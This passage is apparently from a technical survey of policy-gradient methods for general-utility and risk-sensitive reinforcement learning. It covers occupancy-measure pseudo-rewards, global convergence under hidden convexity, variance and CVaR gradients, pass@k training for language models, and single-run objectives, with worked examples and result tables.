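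The table still has one entry for each state-action pair, so the method does not remove the difficulty of large spaces. It also gives the same estimate as counting visits and taking the slopes of F, but takes more work. If we replace the true returns in the formula with averages over n runs, the minimum over r is F at the observed visit frequencies, and the solution in the limit is the ordinary policy gradient for the pseudo-reward at those frequencies.

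Zhang and colleagues prove that the typical error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√n. For an ordinary reward, the bound on the squared error grows with the horizon as 1/(1−γ)⁴. A nonlinear F adds a term that grows as 1/(1−γ)⁶ and is proportional to the square of F's curvature. If the constants are equal and γ = 0.9, this term is 100 times as large as the first. The bound assumes that the agent knows the Q-values and that the slopes of F are bounded, so it doesn't cover entropy unless entropy is smoothed.

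They tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 cells where the agent must reach a goal and falling into a hole ends the run. They compared their gradient estimates with a gradient computed by the chain rule from many extra runs. The cosine similarity between the two, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths, was close to 1 for several utilities. After 100,000 episodes of training with state entropy as the objective, the policy covered the grid much better than random actions did.

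In a third test, some cells had a cost, and the objective was the expected reward plus β log(C − expected cost), where C is the limit on expected cost. The agent earned the most reward and hit the most obstacles with β = 0, and it earned the least reward and hit the fewest obstacles with β = 4. These results confirm that the gradient formula works in a small environment, but the method was compared only with random action and ordinary reward maximisation.

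### Why small steps can reach the best policy

Since F(d_θ) is generally not concave in θ, a gradient method might stop at a suboptimal local maximum. Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions it does not. Their proof compares each gradient step with a policy that the algorithm never has to compute. They construct this policy by mixing the current occupancy measure d with the best one d\* to get (1−α)d + αd\*, then dividing each state-action entry by the total for its state.

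Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, going to B with probability b and choosing Y there with probability q. The current policy has b = q = 0.2, so it ends in Y with probability 0.04 and has an entropy of 0.168. One optimal policy has b = 1 and q = ½, with an entropy of 0.693. An equal mixture of their occupancy measures visits B with probability 0.6 and ends in Y with probability 0.27. The policy with this occupancy measure has b = 0.6 and q = 0.27/0.6 = 0.45. Its entropy is 0.583, above the average of the original two, 0.431. Because F is concave in d, the entropy of the mixture cannot be below this average.

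The proof also needs the new policy to be close to the current one. Suppose that moving d by some distance never moves θ by more than ℓ times that distance. Let D be the largest distance between two occupancy measures, and L the fastest rate at which the gradient of F changes with θ. A gradient step of size 1/L then satisfies

F(next policy)
≥ F(mixed policy) − L × (distance in θ)² (the step maximises a quadratic approximation of F)
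≥ F((1−α)d + αd\*) − α²Lℓ²D² (the mixed policy is close to the current policy in θ)
≥ (1−α) F(d) + α F(d\*) − α²Lℓ²D² (F is concave).

Subtracting both ends from F(d\*) gives

new gap ≤ (1−α) × old gap + α²Lℓ²D².

The inequality for Frank-Wolfe has the same form, with the step size η in place of α, but the user has to choose η and keep the old policies. Here α appears only in the proof, and since the inequality holds for every α between 0 and 1, we can use the best one at each step. The gap after k steps is then at most 4Lℓ²D²/(k+1). The gap shrinks faster if F is strongly concave, which means that it curves downwards by at least μ in every direction. Each step then multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/(1 + Lℓ²/μ). If Lℓ²/μ is 100, the gap halves in about 70 steps.

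Zhang and colleagues conclude that a general utility can be easier to optimise than an ordinary reward, which has no curvature. The negative squared distance to an expert's state-action frequencies is strongly concave. State entropy is generally not strongly concave, because if two actions in a state have the same effect, shifting probability between them changes the occupancy measure d but not the entropy.

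The 1/k rate was new even for ordinary rewards, where the best earlier bound for this method was 1/√k. However, the constants are so large that for 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a uniform start distribution, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 in the normalised return only after nearly 100 billion steps in the worst case.

Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024) give a shorter argument in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, which also studies this structure outside reinforcement learning, for example in airline booking. If a one-to-one map with a well-behaved inverse connects θ to d, the map's matrix of derivatives is invertible, so a zero gradient in θ implies a zero gradient in d. F is concave in d, so such a point is a global maximum. They also show that the gradient's length is at least the gap to the optimum divided by ℓD. If ℓD is 10 and the policy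 is 0.1 below the optimum, the gradient's length is at least 0.01.

### Where the assumptions fail

When the policy is a table of action probabilities, Zhang and colleagues show that the one-to-one map exists if the start distribution gives every state a positive probability. Every d(s) is then at least (1−γ)p₀(s), so we can always divide by d(s). The constant ℓ grows in proportion to 1/p₀(s) for the rarest starting state, and the convergence bound contains ℓ². The condition also keeps the slopes of state entropy finite. With 16 states, a uniform start and γ = 0.9, every state has a frequency of at least 0.00625, and the slopes never exceed 4.1.

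The proof fails without this condition, as a toy example from Fatkhullin and colleagues shows. Restated as a maximisation, the task is to maximise x² for x between 0 and 1. The objective is linear in u = x², but its slope in x is 0 at x = 0, so gradient ascent started there never moves. The agent that could not improve from b = q = 0 is the same case, since with b = q = x it ends in Y with probability x².

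One remedy for an ordinary reward is to start some training runs from each state, which is harmless because one policy is best from all of them. But for a general utility, the best policy depends on the start distribution, as the A/B example showed, so adding starting states would change the problem.

Most implementations use softmax policies, which turn any real numbers into action probabilities. Many values of θ then give the same policy, so the map is not one-to-one. For this case, Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023) assume in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that the map is one-to-one near each θ, with the same ℓ everywhere, which they call a strong assumption.

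The A/B example shows how strong this condition is. Let p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). At θ = −10, the agent almost never chooses Y, and F is 0.693 below its maximum, yet the gradient in θ is only 0.00024. The gradient keeps shrinking as θ falls, so no single ℓ works for every θ, and the guarantee can hold only while the parameters stay in a bounded region.

Neural networks may also be unable to represent the mixed policy that the proof relies on. In the earlier junction example, action 1 leads to room 1, action 2 leads to room 2, and repeating the first action leads to a prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in room 1 and ½ in room 2, and the network cannot tell the three states apart, so it takes action 1 with the same probability a in each. The expected reward is a² + ½(1−a)². From any a below ⅓, gradient ascent ends at a = 0 with a reward of ½, although a = 1 gives 1. A policy that acted differently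 in each room could leave this local maximum gradually, but the network cannot represent one. This problem arises even with an ordinary reward, so for neural policies in general, the theory guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

When F is not concave, the gradient formula still holds, but mixing d with d\* may lower F, so the comparison in the proof fails. The agent may then settle at a local maximum that is not global, even with a tabular policy that can represent any action probabilities in each state.

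### Estimating the pseudo-reward from runs

How hard the pseudo-reward is to estimate depends on F. For some objectives, a few totals are enough. With the objective used for the costly cells in FrozenLake, the pseudo-reward is r − βc/(C − expected cost), so the agent needs to estimate only the expected cost besides the usual returns. The earlier example had a risky action that earns 1 and costs 1, a safe action that earns and costs 0, and a budget of ½. With β = 0.1, this objective is highest in that example when the agent takes the risky action 40% of the time, which keeps the expected cost below the budget by a margin of β.

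Zhang and colleagues also consider an agent that should cover all directions of a feature space. Its objective is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, where φ(s,a) is a list of features. The pseudo-reward is (φ(s,a) · v)², where v is the direction the agent has covered least. If 90% of visits have features (1,0) and 10% have (0,1), v is (0,1), and only visits with features (0,1) earn a reward. The agent needs only a small matrix of averages, whose size doesn't depend on the number of states.

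State entropy, by contrast, requires the frequency of every visited state. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) argues that this needs no extra runs, because the agent estimates the visit frequencies, the pseudo-reward and the Q-values from the same ones. But ∇F is usually nonlinear, so its average over noisy estimates of d differs from its value at the true d. In the A/B example at p = 0.5, the chance that none of 10 runs ends in Y is 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6%, and the estimated slope for Y is then infinite.

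The paper also proposes an algorithm for estimating d, but it wrongly updates each state's frequency from that of the next state, as a critic does with values. A state's frequency depends on the frequencies of the states that lead to it. For example, if a run starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there, with γ = ½, both states have frequency ½. With the true start distribution, the update gives state 2 a frequency of 0, because no run starts there and it leads only to itself. An agent maximising entropy would then give state 2 the highest reward. The paper's pseudocode replaces the start distribution with a uniform one, which makes the estimates equal for all states under every policy. The paper reports no experiments that could have revealed this problem. Estimating d by counting discounted visits avoids it.

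### Reducing the noise

An estimate of the gradient from a single run is noisy, and averaging many runs per update takes a lot of data. Barakat and colleagues' 2023 method uses one run per update and keeps a running estimate of the gradient, which it corrects after each update for the change in policy. It computes the correction by evaluating the new run under both the current and the previous parameters, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. The method applies the same correction to its table of visit frequencies. It also computes each gradient with the pseudo-reward from the previous update, which keeps the errors in the two estimates from depending on the same run.

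The new run comes from the current policy, so the method has to reweight it before using it to evaluate the previous policy. The weight is the ratio of the run's probabilities under the previous and current policies, which is the product of the ratios for its individual actions. Suppose the previous policy chose between two actions with probability 0.5 each and the current one uses 0.51 and 0.49. Over 100 such choices, the weight can be anywhere from 0.14 to 7.5. Most earlier papers assumed that the variance of these weights is bounded. Barakat and colleagues guarantee a bound by making every update the same length α. For a tabular softmax policy and runs of H steps, the weight then never exceeds exp(2Hα), which is 1.22 for H = 100 and α = 0.001.

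This method provably brings the average length of the gradient below ε after about 1/ε³ runs, compared with 1/ε⁴ for plain policy gradients. If F is concave and the strong assumption about the map from parameters to visit frequencies holds, it comes within about ε of the best value of F after roughly 1/ε² runs. A 2021 method reached the same rates, but it required large batches of runs and an additional setting that depends on the problem.

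Fatkhullin and colleagues show that plain stochastic gradient steps, using one sample each, reach the global optimum to within ε in on the order of 1/ε³ steps, or 1/ε if F is strongly concave. Their method needs no correction for differences between policies and can handle constraints on the parameters. However, their theorem requires unbiased gradient estimates, and estimated visit frequencies generally give biased ones when ∇F is nonlinear.

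### Models of the visit frequencies

A table of frequencies is infeasible in large spaces, so researchers fit a model of the occupancy measure instead. Barakat and colleagues (2023) fit a linear function of given features by least squares. They prove that the gradient falls below ε after about 1/ε⁴ samples, up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the true frequencies.

*Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of the least-squares fit, which measures the error only at states drawn from the start distribution. If a robot always starts in the same position, the fit checks the estimate only at that position. The error bound also grows as the rarest starting state becomes rarer, so it depends on the number of states even when the start distribution is uniform.

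The 2025 paper instead uses maximum likelihood. The agent collects states by running its policy and chooses the model parameters that make these states most probable. If the model has m parameters and can represent the true distribution exactly, the total error of the estimated frequencies shrinks as √(m/n) with n sampled states, up to a logarithm. For m = 100, a failure probability of 10% and the model's other constants set to 1, the bound guarantees a total error of at most 0.1 after about 92 million samples, regardless of the number of states. This requires a demanding assumption, that the model can represent the true distribution for every policy that training produces. One of the proposed models, a softmax over states, also requires a sum over all states, which takes a lot of computation in a large space. Mixtures of Gaussian distributions avoid this sum.

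The published guarantees use different measures of success. The 2025 paper's rate of m/ε² is for a squared gradient length below ε, which corresponds to m/ε⁴ for a gradient length below ε. The table uses gradient length throughout and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Method | Estimate of visit frequencies | Samples for a gradient below ε | Samples for F within ε of the best, if F is concave |
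|---|---|---|---|
| Barakat and colleagues (2023), variance reduction | table | 1/ε³ | about 1/ε² |
| Barakat and colleagues (2023), least squares | linear in given features | 1/ε⁴, up to a fixed error | no guarantee |
| Barakat and colleagues (2025), maximum likelihood | model with m parameters | m/ε⁴ | m/ε⁴ |
| Fatkhullin and colleagues | none, but needs unbiased gradients | not comparable | 1/ε³, or 1/ε if strongly concave |

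The tabular rate is better in ε but omits its dependence on the number of states and actions, so the learned model can be more efficient in a large space. All the guarantees in the last column depend on an assumption about the map from θ to d that neural policies do not generally satisfy.

Barakat and colleagues tested maximum likelihood on imitation tasks, where the objective is the expected reward minus the KL divergence from an expert's visit frequencies. They used multi-agent grid worlds with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 joint states. Counting visits worked fairly well in the smallest world, but the model fitted by maximum likelihood did much better in the larger ones. The model also beat counting on a grid in a continuous navigation task. The method could also be trained on a StarCraft battle of three units against four, but counting was infeasible there, so the result has no baseline. The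 researchers describe these experiments as a proof of concept and do not claim to beat methods designed for imitation.

### Steps measured in visit frequencies

The pseudo-reward is accurate only near the current policy, so the size of each update matters. Proximal methods such as PPO limit the update with a KL penalty for leaving the current policy or a similar device. Milosevic and Scherf show that such methods approximately perform mirror descent on the occupancy measure. Each update maximises the tangent to F at the current d, minus a penalty for moving away from d. The tangent is exact for an ordinary reward and a local approximation for a nonlinear F, but the update is the same in both cases.

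When the policy is a table of action probabilities, an update with a KL penalty multiplies each probability by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the A/B example with p = 0.5 and η = 1, the odds of choosing Y over X at B rise from 1 to 3, 5 and 7 over three updates, so p rises to 0.75, 0.83 and 0.875, approaching the optimum of 1.

If the agent always starts at B, the same update moves p from 0.1 to the optimal 0.5 in one step. With η = 2, p alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. An unlimited step gives the full best response to the pseudo-reward, and in the earlier example that response alternated between "always X" and "always Y".

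A KL penalty on action probabilities only partly limits how far d moves, because small changes add up over a run. Suppose an agent in a long corridor raises its probability of moving right from 0.5 to 0.55 in every cell. The KL divergence is only 0.005 per state, but after 100 steps the agent is on average 10 cells further to the right, where the old pseudo-reward may be badly wrong. Milosevic and Scherf argue that the penalty should measure distance between occupancy measures. Their method, Hessian Policy Gradient, derives this distance from the curvature of a convex function of d.

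The demonstration uses a 5 × 5 grid, where a mixture of two policies has to be as diverse as possible while staying close to the visit frequencies of a given policy. The method found a nearly optimal solution, and the experiment compares it with the solution from an ordinary policy gradient with a Lagrange multiplier. The diversity objective being maximised is convex, so no theorem rules out suboptimal local maxima here. A single small grid is also weak evidence for larger problems.

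### Uncertainty about F itself

All these methods assume that the designer has specified F correctly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a family of utilities F_ξ, where ξ ranges over a set of plausible values, and maximise the worst case:

max over θ of min over ξ of F_ξ(d_θ).

If ξ is an uncertain reward table and F_ξ is linear in the occupancy measure, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a worst-case reward. If ξ is the Lagrange multiplier on a cost constraint, the problem is the Lagrangian game for constrained MDPs.

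For a fixed ξ, the gradient in θ is the ordinary policy gradient with ∇F_ξ(d_θ) as the pseudo-reward. Liu and colleagues' first algorithm uses an inner loop to find the worst ξ for the current policy, then takes one policy gradient step against it. If F_ξ is strongly convex in ξ, the worst ξ is unique and changes smoothly with the policy, so the worst-case objective has a well-defined gradient. If the estimation errors are also small enough, the algorithm converges to a stationary point, and the average squared gradient after K steps is of order 1/√K.

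Strong convexity can fail for realistic kinds of uncertainty. Suppose an agent should cover all directions of a feature space, but the features at deployment may be a different linear combination of the raw measurements from those in training. The smallest eigenvalue is then neither convex nor concave in ξ. The inner loop can find different local minima depending on where it starts, and the updates to θ and ξ can cycle without converging. The second algorithm adds penalties that keep θ and ξ near their recent values, and computes each update from the gradient at a point one step ahead. A measure of its distance from a stationary point shrinks as (log K)/K. The proof assumes that the joint updates never point away from some fixed solution.

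Liu and colleagues tested the first algorithm by training a language model with 70 million parameters to be helpful within a limit on harmful output. The objective converged, but it is linear in both d and ξ, so the test did not involve a nonlinear utility. The convergence theorem also does not cover this objective without an extra penalty on ξ. Liu and colleagues tested the second algorithm on the feature-coverage objective in a small synthetic MDP, where it also converged.

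## Policy gradients for risk and other return-distribution goals

The Bellman recursion on the original states fails for most goals that depend on how the return varies from run to run, such as a low variance or a high CVaR. Policy gradient methods can still optimise these goals, because they can estimate how the distribution of returns changes with the policy without assigning values to states.

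### Weighting whole runs

Let P_θ(τ) be the probability of a run τ under the policy with parameters θ, and Z its return. The expected utility E[f(Z)] is the sum of P_θ(τ) f(Z) over all runs, and only P_θ(τ) depends on θ. Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P,

∇_θ E[f(Z)] = E[ f(Z) ∇_θ log P_θ(τ) ], where ∇_θ log P_θ(τ) = Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ).

The second equation holds because the probability of a run is a product of transition and action probabilities, and the transition probabilities do not depend on θ. Statisticians call the sum in that equation the score of the run. To estimate the gradient, the agent runs its policy, multiplies each run's score by f(Z) and averages the results, which requires neither a recursion nor a model of the environment. It can subtract any constant from f(Z) to try to reduce noise without changing the expected estimate, because the probabilities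 of all runs add up to 1 and the average score is therefore 0.

In an earlier example, the agent arrives at M with a total of 0 or 1, equally often, and needs a total of at least 2. It can take a sure 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose it gambles half the time, so that the score is 2 for gambling and −2 for taking the sure reward. Of all runs, 1/8 succeed by gambling from 0, 1/8 by gambling from 1, and 1/4 by taking the sure reward from 1. If the policy depends only on M, the gradient is (1/8 + 1/8) × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 0, which is correct because no such policy succeeds more than half the time. If the policy also depends on the total, the gradient with respect to the probability of gambling is 1/4 at a total of 0 and −1/4 at a total of 1. Gradient ascent then leads to the best policy.

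The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. With an ordinary return, the agent can ignore rewards that came before an action and use a critic to average out the luck that came after it. A nonlinear f(Z) does not split into a sum of per-reward terms, so every action in a run gets the same weight. Suppose a run consists of 100 independent fair coin tosses, each paying 1 or 0. The slope of the expected return in the probability that the first toss pays is 1. Weighting the score by the whole return minus its mean estimates this slope with a standard deviation of about 10 per run, because the other 99 payments add noise. It takes about 10,000 runs to reduce the error to 0.1. Weighting the score by only the first toss's payment minus ½ gives exactly 1 on every run.

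### The variance

Write J for the mean return. The variance is E[Z²] − J², and its gradient is

∇Var = E[ Z² × score ] − 2J ∇J = E[ (Z² − 2JZ) × score ].

The term J∇J is a product of two averages, and the agent can't estimate both from a single run. If it used the run's own return Z in place of J, the weight would become Z² − 2Z² = −Z², and an agent trying to lower the variance would raise E[Z²]. The agent therefore needs an estimate of J from other runs.

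Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, keep two running estimates, J̃ for the mean and Ṽ for the variance. After each run, J̃ moves a small step towards Z, and Ṽ moves a small step towards Z² − J̃². The policy changes with much smaller steps, so the estimates have time to catch up with it. To maximise the mean while keeping the variance below a limit b, they subtract λ times the squared excess over the limit. Each run's score then gets the weight

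Z − 2λ max(0, Ṽ − b) (Z² − 2J̃Z).

While the variance is below the limit, this is the ordinary policy gradient. Tamar and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum of the penalised objective. A guarantee of the global optimum is unlikely, because the problem is NP-hard in general.

The method can get stuck in the earlier example, where both branches offer a choice between 3 and 0. If the agent takes 3 on a share p of runs, a run that returns 3 has the weight 3 − 9 + 18p = 18p − 6 for mean minus variance. This weight is negative when p is below ⅓, so the agent learns to avoid 3.

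In a simulated portfolio problem, the agent repeatedly chose whether to invest in an asset that sometimes defaulted and that it could not sell for several steps. Maximising the mean return gave a risky policy with a higher gain than the policy trained under a variance limit. Maximising the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, gave a policy that almost never bought the asset.

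### The tail

CVaR is the maximum over thresholds z of z − (1/α) E[shortfall below z], and the best threshold is the α-quantile q. A small change in θ also moves q, but at the maximum the slope in z is zero, so to first order the move has no effect. We can therefore hold z at q and apply the likelihood-ratio formula to the expected shortfall:

∇CVaR = (1/α) E[ min(Z − q, 0) × score ].

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derive the same formula in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* by differentiating the average over the tail, whose boundary shifts with the policy.

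When the agent applies the ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs, it must also subtract q from their returns, and no other constant will do. If we add 100 to every return, the CVaR of every policy rises by 100, so the gradient should stay the same. Without subtracting q, each of the worst runs would get 100/α more weight, and the agent would learn to have more runs in the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from not subtracting q can be arbitrarily large.

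With N runs, q is estimated as the ⌈αN⌉-th lowest return. Take α = 0.2 and ten runs that return 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 and 12. The worst fifth are the runs that return 1 and 4, so the estimate of q is 4. The run that returned 1 has weight (1 − 4)/(0.2 × 10) = −1.5. The run that returned 4 has weight 0 because its return equals the estimate of q. The eight better runs also have weight 0, so the update only makes the actions of the run that returned 1 less likely.

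The estimated quantile is biased, which biases the gradient, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum if the number of runs per update grows, even very slowly, and the returns are continuous. They tested the method on Tetris, scored so that waiting to clear several lines at once was risky but earned more points. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, the agent scored lower on average than an ordinary policy gradient agent but higher in its worst games. It avoided leaving deep wells in the stack, which score well once filled but make the stack taller. At α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, sampling bad games more often and reweighting them made training converge more than twice as fast.

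### Wasted runs and blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two weaknesses of this gradient. The first is that the agent learns from at most a fraction α of its runs, so it needs about 1/α times as many as an ordinary policy gradient method. With α = 0.05 and 400 runs per update, at most 19 runs have a nonzero weight.

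They call the second weakness blindness to success. The weights are never positive, so the agent learns only from its worst runs and may never learn from a good strategy it already uses. Learning stops completely if more than a fraction α of runs share the same lowest return, because q then equals that return and every weight is 0. If β is the share of runs with the lowest return, the probability of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most n exp(−2N(β − α)²). For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, this probability is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches lower the bound because they make the estimate of q more accurate.

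In their Guarded Maze, reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses 1, up to 32. A short path crosses a zone where, on 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher mean return, but a longer path does better in its worst 5% of runs. During CVaR training, up to half of the runs took the long path, yet none of them was among the worst 5% that the optimiser used. After about ten updates, nearly all the runs it used avoided both the guard and the target and scored −32, so the gradient was zero.

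CeSoR addresses this problem with two changes. It starts training with α = 1, which is the ordinary objective, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training, so that early updates include good runs. This change alone teaches the agent to take the short path. CeSoR therefore also learns which conditions lead to bad returns, such as frequent guards and large guard penalties, samples them more often, and reweights the runs to correct for the extra sampling.

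| Method in the Guarded Maze | Mean return | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional Q-learning trained for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The third row shows that the problem is not specific to policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues designed the maze to have this trap, but CeSoR also helped elsewhere. In a driving game at α = 0.01, it reduced the CVaR cost by 28%. In a task of renting servers for a website, its CVaR cost was 44% lower than the ordinary policy gradient's and 17% lower than the CVaR gradient's. The CVaR gradient agent always rented eight servers, while the CeSoR agent usually rented five and added more at peaks. CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, which is often not possible outside a simulator.

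### Ordinary algorithms on a larger state

The mean J in the variance gradient and the quantile q in the CVaR gradient have the same role. Each is the number b that maximises

b + E[ u(Z − b) ],

with u(x) = x − x² for mean minus variance and u(x) = min(x/α, 0) for CVaR. The maximum over b of such an expression is an optimised certainty equivalent, a class that also includes exponential utility. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, reduce all of these objectives to ordinary reinforcement learning. As in the search over CVaR thresholds, they fix b and add the remaining budget, b minus the rewards so far, to the state. A critic is valid again on these augmented states, and the agent no longer has to credit whole runs.

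In each round, an ordinary algorithm supplies a policy for the augmented states and an estimate V(s₁,b) of its value from the start state s₁ with budget b. The agent then starts with the budget that maximises b + V(s₁,b). It doesn't have to learn how the budget changes, because it can subtract each reward itself. If the ordinary algorithm explores by planning optimistically, the total shortfall from the best possible risk score is at most the algorithm's ordinary regret bound times the largest absolute value of u. For CVaR with returns between 0 and 1, this factor is 1/α, so at α = 0.05 the bound is 20 times as large as for the mean. If regret grows as the square root of the number of runs, guaranteeing the same average gap then takes 400 times as many runs.

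Policy gradient algorithms do not explore in this way, so Wang and colleagues start their training runs with budgets drawn uniformly from the set of possible returns, which must be finite. This does not change the solution, because the augmented problem is an ordinary MDP, where one policy is best from every budget. The bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of possible returns. For natural policy gradient with a table of softmax parameters and exact values, the average shortfall shrinks as 1/K over K rounds. This guarantees convergence to a global optimum, whereas the results for the direct variance and CVaR gradients cover only local optima.

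Training from many budgets should also help against blindness to success. In the maze with a budget of 0, a run that returns −32 has a shortfall of 32 and a run that returns 2 has none, so the gradient favours the long path over staying put. Wang and colleagues did not test this, as their experiments use a two-state MDP. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75. At α = 0.25, the best policy gambles after a 0 and takes the sure reward after a 1, which gives a CVaR of 0.75. A policy that ignores the first reward gets at most 0.5. The optimistic method reached 0.75 and the policy gradient method 0.71. With neural networks, training first stalled at a policy that ignored the first reward, then found the best one after about 8,000 steps.

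### The best of several answers

Some goals concern the top of the distribution instead. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes an upper-tail counterpart of the CVaR gradient that updates the policy only on runs whose reward exceeds a chosen quantile. Developers of language models have a related goal when they sample k answers to a question and count it as solved if at least one is right. Pass@k is the probability that this happens, and max@k is the expected highest reward among the k answers.

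Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained models for use with a verifier that picks the best of N answers (*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, 2024). The models learned to mix their best answers with more diverse ones. A developer can also train a model to give a single answer as good as the best of N. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach with training for repeated sampling.

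Diverse answers help when the model is unsure. Suppose half of the questions require answer X and half require Y, and the model cannot tell them apart. Any mix of X and Y has a pass@1 of ½. Always answering X also gives a pass@2 of ½, but flipping a fair coin for each attempt gives ¾.

Max@k is a concave function of the probabilities of whole answers, so its slopes serve as pseudo-rewards. Up to a constant, the slope for an answer is k times its expected improvement, the average amount by which its reward exceeds the best of k − 1 other answers. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a right answer improves on the others only if they are all wrong. Its weight is therefore

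k (1 − p)^(k−1).

At k = 8, this is 3.8 for a question the model gets right one time in ten, and 0.06 for one it gets right half the time. *RSPO* (2025) makes the same point with k = 10. At a success rate of one half, the model gets all ten answers wrong less than once in 1,000 times, so further training on that question is redundant.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, estimate these weights from n sampled answers, where n can be larger than k, by averaging over all groups of k answers among the n. Each right answer gets a weight of k/n times the fraction of groups of k − 1 other sampled answers that contain only wrong answers. Wrong answers get 0.

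| Right answers among 16 | Weight of each, k = 1 | Weight of each, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0006 |

Two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, were trained using 16 answers per question on mathematics problems and on the easy public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved, averaged over three training runs.

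| Model and task | Pass@1, trained with k = 1 | Pass@1, trained with k = 8 | Pass@16, trained with k = 1 | Pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2, puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1, puzzles | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics, training for eight answers slightly lowered the quality of a single answer. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) connects this kind of drop to the extra weight on questions that the model rarely solves. Training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1 avoided the drop and still raised pass@k for larger k. On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, and Gemma 2 found a right answer at any point to only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% for k = 8. Walder and Karkhanis attribute the difference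 to better exploration. An action-entropy bonus helped much less, with a pass@16 of 8.9 on the puzzles. Setting k equal to n also did worse than k = 8, probably because averaging over only one group makes the estimate noisier.

These weights are never negative, so their average is above zero, which adds noise to the gradient. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a baseline that makes each batch's weights sum to zero. An answer's weight becomes k/n times the difference between the average best reward in groups of k that include it and the average best reward in groups of k that do not. With one right answer among 16 and k = 8, the right answer keeps its weight of 0.5, and each wrong answer gets ½ × (7/15 − 8/15) = −0.033. Each answer's baseline has to leave out that answer's own reward, or the gradient becomes biased.

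They trained models with three and seven billion parameters with k = 2 and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Pass@256 was 2.4% higher for the smaller model and 5.2% higher for the larger one than with Walder and Karkhanis's weights. For the smaller model, a proxy for gradient variance was 77.4% lower at the end of training. GRPO, which rewards each answer separately, remained competitive when the test allowed only a few answers per question.

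## When the objective is judged on a single run

Methods for general utilities maximise F(d), where d gives visit frequencies averaged over infinitely many runs. But many agents get only one run that counts. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a trading strategy, which cannot replay the market, and a robot that leaves its simulator for the real world.

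Let d_run be the visit frequencies of one run, so that d = E[d_run]. There are then two ways to score a policy:

averaged objective: F( E[d_run] )
single-run objective: E[ F(d_run) ].

If F is concave, the single-run objective is never higher than the averaged one. This is Jensen's inequality, and it follows from the tangent bound F(d_run) ≤ F(d) + ∇F(d) · (d_run − d), which holds for every run. Averaging over runs removes the last term because d_run equals d on average. If F is linear, the tangent is F itself and the two objectives are equal, so the distinction does not arise for ordinary rewards or for a limit on average fuel use.

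The gap depends on how much runs differ. For entropy, it is the average KL divergence of d_run from d. For the negative squared distance to an expert, it is the run-to-run variance of each visit frequency, summed over all entries.

### Why memory helps

Suppose an agent makes two visits in a run, each to X or Y. A fair coin flip determines the first. The agent then reaches a junction that looks the same whichever it visited, and chooses the second. The objective is the entropy of the two visits in that run.

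| Policy at the junction | Average share of X and Y | Averaged objective | Single-run objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | ¾, ¼ | 0.562 | 0.347 |
| Fair coin | ½, ½ | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Whichever state the run has not visited | ½, ½ | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The fair coin splits its visits evenly on average, but half of its runs repeat the first visit and have an entropy of 0. Any other policy without memory also repeats the first visit at least half the time, so none has an average single-run entropy above 0.347. An agent that remembers its first visit can avoid repeating it and score 0.693 on every run. The averaged objective gives this agent and the coin the same score.

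Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe a similar case in which an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to explore both. A policy that tosses a coin whenever the agent is in the middle explores the same room twice on half the runs.

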